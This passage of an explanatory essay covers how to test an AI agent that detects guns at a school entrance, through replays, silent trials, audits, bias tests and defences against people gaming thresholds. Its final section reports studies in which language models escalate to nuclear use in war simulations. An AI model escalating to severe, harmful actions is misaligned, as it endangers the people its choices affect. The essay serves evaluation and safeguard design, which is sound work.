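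The simplest change that should help is to ask the reviewer less often, and only when the answer could change what the agent does. Mixing staged images of guns into the queue should also help, because the reviewer would then see guns more often. Airports do this by adding fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software has to mark the staged images so that a correct answer never sends anyone to the entrance.

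The system could also require the reviewer to describe what is in the person's hand before approving a severe action. This takes a few seconds and makes it harder to approve by reflex, though reviewers may start typing "gun" automatically.

Deference is harder to prevent, because a good handover includes the agent's probability, which may sway the person who reads it. Changing the order in which people see the information can help. A reviewer who is there to provide independent evidence should look at the image and give an answer before seeing the probability and the other explanations. The security manager, who has to decide what the school does, should get everything at once, including the reviewer's answer.

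## Testing the policy and guarding against people who adapt to it

Any of the school's loss table, written rule and process for handing decisions over could be wrong. Before allowing the agent to lock a door, the school can test them by replaying past cases and by running the system on live cases without letting it influence anyone. *AI as an intervention*, which is about medical AI, recommends both tests.

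### Replays and silent trials

In a replay, the agent processes old recordings and the designer notes which response level it would have chosen. The designer should add up the losses at each level instead of counting errors. Imagine two versions of the agent processing the same four million harmless scenes:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary alerts | 390 | 85 |
| Unnecessary lockdowns | 10 | 5 |
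| Unnecessary police calls | 0 | 10 |
| All false alarms | 400 | 100 |
| Total loss | 490 | 635 |

Version B makes a quarter as many errors, so a comparison of accuracy would favor it, but it does more harm because it sends armed police to ten harmless people. The footage contains no guns, so the school has to measure missed guns separately in staged tests.

Testers should also split the results by conditions such as rain and dusk. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) did this for AI systems that describe police body-camera video. Of the events the best system reported, 13.6 percent had no support in the recording. Every system did worse on long recordings and noisy audio, which a single average would have hidden.

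Old recordings may differ from what the agent will encounter, so a silent trial runs the system on live cases while hiding its output from the people doing the work. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling caused by a blockage, in infants. In development, when given one infant with the condition and one without, the model ranked them correctly 90 percent of the time. On live patients that fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for this, the figure was 85 to 91 percent in two more silent datasets.

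A British chest X-ray project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, also used its silent period to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Health care still has no formal guidelines for such trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*.

A fully silent trial would be hard to defend at a school, because the agent might be 95 percent sure of a gun and tell nobody. The school can instead let the agent send real alerts but only log when it would have locked the doors or called the police. Staff then record what they found each time the agent would have locked the doors.

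### Ruling out rare errors

A test with no wrongful police calls is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of such calls is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on *r* after *n* cases with no errors is about 3/*n*.

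After 300 cases without a wrongful call, the rate of wrongful calls could still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a wrongful call, or about 47,000 if there is one during the test. If the cases are harmless objects that the detector flags, a school that gets one a week would need 577 years to collect 30,000. A thousand such schools could do it in seven months, provided that nobody changed the software during that time.

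The cases also have to be independent and typical of real use. Thirty thousand frames of one umbrella are closer to one case than to 30,000, and a test done only in summer doesn't cover winter coats.

Testing the parts separately takes far fewer cases, but it assumes that their errors are independent. If that were true of the two reviewers who share a still image, they would both misjudge 1 harmless object in 2,500. The actual rate is about 1 in 62, so the school has to test them together. It can check for some other errors without counting cases, for example by inspecting the code that blocks police calls below 90 percent.

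### Finding the misses nobody sees

When the agent alerts staff, someone goes to the entrance and finds out what the object was. If it only logs the image, nobody checks, so a gun that is never fired leaves the same record as an umbrella. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded outcome as *Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*, where *Y*\* is the truth and *Z* is 1 if the truth was discovered and 0 if not. If a gun is coded as 1, an unchecked gun is recorded as 0, the same as a harmless object. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child-protection hotlines, where the outcome is known only for the calls that staff decide to take further.

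Random audits reveal these misses by having someone check a sample of the cases in which the agent did nothing. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited an AI model's labels for 350 LinkedIn records and found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Checking only the records the model had flagged would have uncovered the 8 false positives but none of the 62 misses.

Audits usually concentrate on suspicious cases, which is sensible but distorts the average. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each true outcome equals its score. The real average is 0.5, but an auditor who checks everything above 0.5 and almost nothing below it will get an average near 0.75. Giving every case some chance of an audit, and weighting each result by the inverse of that chance, corrects the distortion. If the auditor checks one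 low-scoring case in 100, each miss found there counts as 100.

For the school, an audit's usefulness depends heavily on which cases it samples. With the earlier figures, the detector misses about one gun per 20 million scenes, so random checks of unflagged video would almost never find one, and the school has to use staged tests instead. But about 1 in 2,000 of the flagged objects that the reviewer dismisses is a gun, and a second person could feasibly check every dismissed object.

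Random audits are better for measuring errors than for preventing them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline for its own methods, which select decisions to audit based on the AI's confidence. Random auditing has to check 95 percent of the AI's decisions to guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent however bad the AI is.

### Testing for unequal errors

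A low average error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Psychologists have studied such errors in people since at least 2001, when Keith Payne showed participants a Black or a white face and then a gun or a tool. According to the summary in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, participants recognized guns faster and tools more slowly after seeing a Black face, and were more likely to mistake tools for weapons when they had to answer quickly.

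Correll and colleagues had participants decide whether to "shoot" people on a screen holding either a gun or a harmless object. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, participants with 630 milliseconds to respond shot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed white ones. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tended to appear in their response times instead of their errors. *Pulling away from the trigger*, by contrast, found no racial difference for unarmed targets, but participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. Because a racial difference can appear in misses without appearing in false alarms, a test has to measure both.

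These were laboratory tasks that gave people a fraction of a second to respond, and a reviewer at the school has many seconds. Showing the reviewer the object first, with the face hidden, would still be sensible.

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models 928 home surveillance videos, 39 percent of which showed a theft or break-in. Gemini 1.0 never said that a crime was happening, but when asked whether to call the police, it said yes 46 percent of the time. The models' recommendations varied with the racial makeup of the neighborhood, which the prompt didn't include, but not with the person's skin tone.

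*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven models emergency calls that either did or didn't describe the suspect as a Black man. The description had no measurable overall effect in three of the five scenarios. It slightly raised the urgency the models assigned to a drunk man outside a bar, and in the most racially loaded scenario it lowered the urgency that seven of the eleven models assigned in English. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) changed the skin color of people in test videos, and nearly all the differences between skin tones disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. The videos may not have been realistic enough to reveal a bias.

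None of this shows whether the school's own detector is fair. Ordinary footage won't show this either, because false alarms are so rare. If the detector flagged one harmless scene in 10,000 for one group and two for another, the school would need over 200,000 scenes of each group to have a good chance of noticing. Comparing paired images is more efficient. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) creates such images by editing only the face in a real photograph. The school could do this with photographs of people holding umbrellas and replicas, changing the skin color of the hands as well as the face.

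Testing should compare the groups at each response level, because a modest gap can become a huge one at the top. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examined a screening rule that flags anyone who matches at least a certain number of attributes. In census data, the average number of matches was 2.5 times as high in the most exposed group as in the least exposed. The most exposed group had about 4 times as many false alerts when the rule required three matches, and 107 times as many when it required seven. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms for everyone but can leave a single group with nearly all the remaining ones, which at the school would be the police calls.

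### When people adapt

People in a replay or a silent trial aren't responding to the agent, but once it is in use, some will try to stay just below a threshold. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" can then change their own features, which takes money or effort. For example, a school might admit pupils partly by the number of books in their homes. That number predicts success at first, but stops doing so once parents buy books only to get their children admitted.

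In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a family will pay up to 2 to get in. If each book costs 0.1 and the threshold is 100 books, every family with more than 80 will buy enough to reach it. The school can roughly restore its original selection by raising the threshold to 120, but a family that already owns 105 books has to buy 15 more.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule for some cost functions, and prove that finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

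Adjusting the threshold works only if evasion is difficult. If a payment agent seeks approval for payments of $1,000 or more, a fraudster can easily ask for $990 instead, and if the limit drops to $900, the fraudster can ask for $890. A pupil can just as easily put a gun in a bag. The detector's 95 percent detection rate applies to visible guns, so no threshold will help it detect a hidden one.

Random checks below the threshold can make cheating unprofitable. Take a cheat who gains 1 if nobody checks and loses 9 if someone does. If the agent checks a share *q* of cases, the cheat's expected gain is

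(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 1 − 10*q*

This is zero when *q* is 0.1, so checking one case in ten removes the incentive. If a check recognizes only 80 percent of cheats, and the cheats it misses keep their gain, the agent has to check one case in eight.

This is a simple inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the usual version, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, one sometimes cheating and the other sometimes checking. If nobody cheated, the inspector would have no reason to check, and then cheating would become worthwhile again. A designer can avoid this cycle by programming the software to keep checking at a fixed rate even when the checks find nothing.

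But random checks can deter only people who would actually suffer the loss of 9. They may deter an employee who would lose a job, but not a gunman who expects to die or a fraudster whom no court can reach.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to Hardt and colleagues' model. Cheating stops when the expected loss from being caught, which is the chance of detection times the amount lost, is at least as large as the gain from cheating. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsify a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and being caught costs another 2. At a 5 percent chance of detection, falsifying costs 0.3 on average, which is less than earning the credential. At 40 percent it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

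They also show that more checking isn't always better, because checks sometimes accuse honest people. The best amount is just enough to deter cheating. An organization that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while someone who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks with mild ones.

People can also get around a threshold by splitting one harm into small steps, such as ten payments of $990. Each extra step adds another chance of being caught. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one audit has a 32 percent chance of finding a particular fault, and three audits have a 69 percent chance. If the payment agent checks one payment in ten, it has an 88 percent chance of checking at least one of 20 small payments. But it will find nothing wrong if it looks at that payment alone. The agent needs a running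 total for each recipient, and the reviewer needs to see the earlier payments.

People may also provoke false alarms, to get out of an exam or to teach staff to ignore alerts. If pranks made harmless flags ten times as common, the probability of a gun after a flag would fall below the threshold for alerting staff, as on the rainy days. An agent that updated its estimate automatically would then stop sending alerts, even for a real gun. The school should deal with the pranksters and require a person to approve any change that turns alerts off.

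Before release, the school should also pay people who know the rule to try to beat it. One of them could test whether someone at the intercom can stall by appearing to cooperate, since the quiet lock is designed to respond more mildly to people who cooperate.

### Publishing the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defense against people adapting to a policy, because information leaks out and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. Someone who knows only that a payment limit lies between zero and $10,000 can find it to within $10 in ten attempts, by halving the range each time. Secrecy also prevents pupils and parents from objecting to a threshold, and a check can't deter people who don't know about it.

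Publishing a threshold does the most damage when people can measure and control the quantity it applies to, as a fraudster can with the size of a payment. A pupil can't see the probability that the agent assigns to an object, so the school takes little risk by announcing that it won't call armed police below 90 percent. It can also publish its response levels, its loss table and the share of cases it audits, but it should keep secret the angles and objects that fool the detector. It should choose which cases to audit at random, so that people can't predict them even if they know the rate.

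### Whether language models escalate

If a language model chooses the response level, the designer also has to test whether it tends to choose severe ones. Most of the evidence on this tendency comes from simulated wars, which differ greatly from a school entrance but do test how models choose from a graded list of actions.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, had five models play eight nations for 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), by Elbaum and Panter, reran a simplified version with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and nuclear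 actions disappeared. But the score didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used these weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. But there were few games, and only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

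In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, 30 times for each combination of scenario and language. Five launched nearly every time. In an evenly balanced conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. The set-up favoured a launch, because the prompt stated that the model's leaders expected it to win, ruled out retaliation and didn't mention civilians. The results are therefore better evidence that the prompt's language can change a decision than that these models are warlike.

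The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose to use the weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information.

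The inconsistency is more worrying for a designer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

These studies report different escalation rates, largely because they set up the choice so differently, but they all find that a model's choice can change with details that shouldn't matter. The school can avoid much of this problem by having a language model only describe the scene, while ordinary code applies the thresholds. If the model chooses the response level, the school should run every staged scene many times, in different wordings and languages, with and without a deadline. If the same umbrella leads to an alert in four runs and a call to armed police in the fifth, the model has failed the test, even though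 its usual answer is right.
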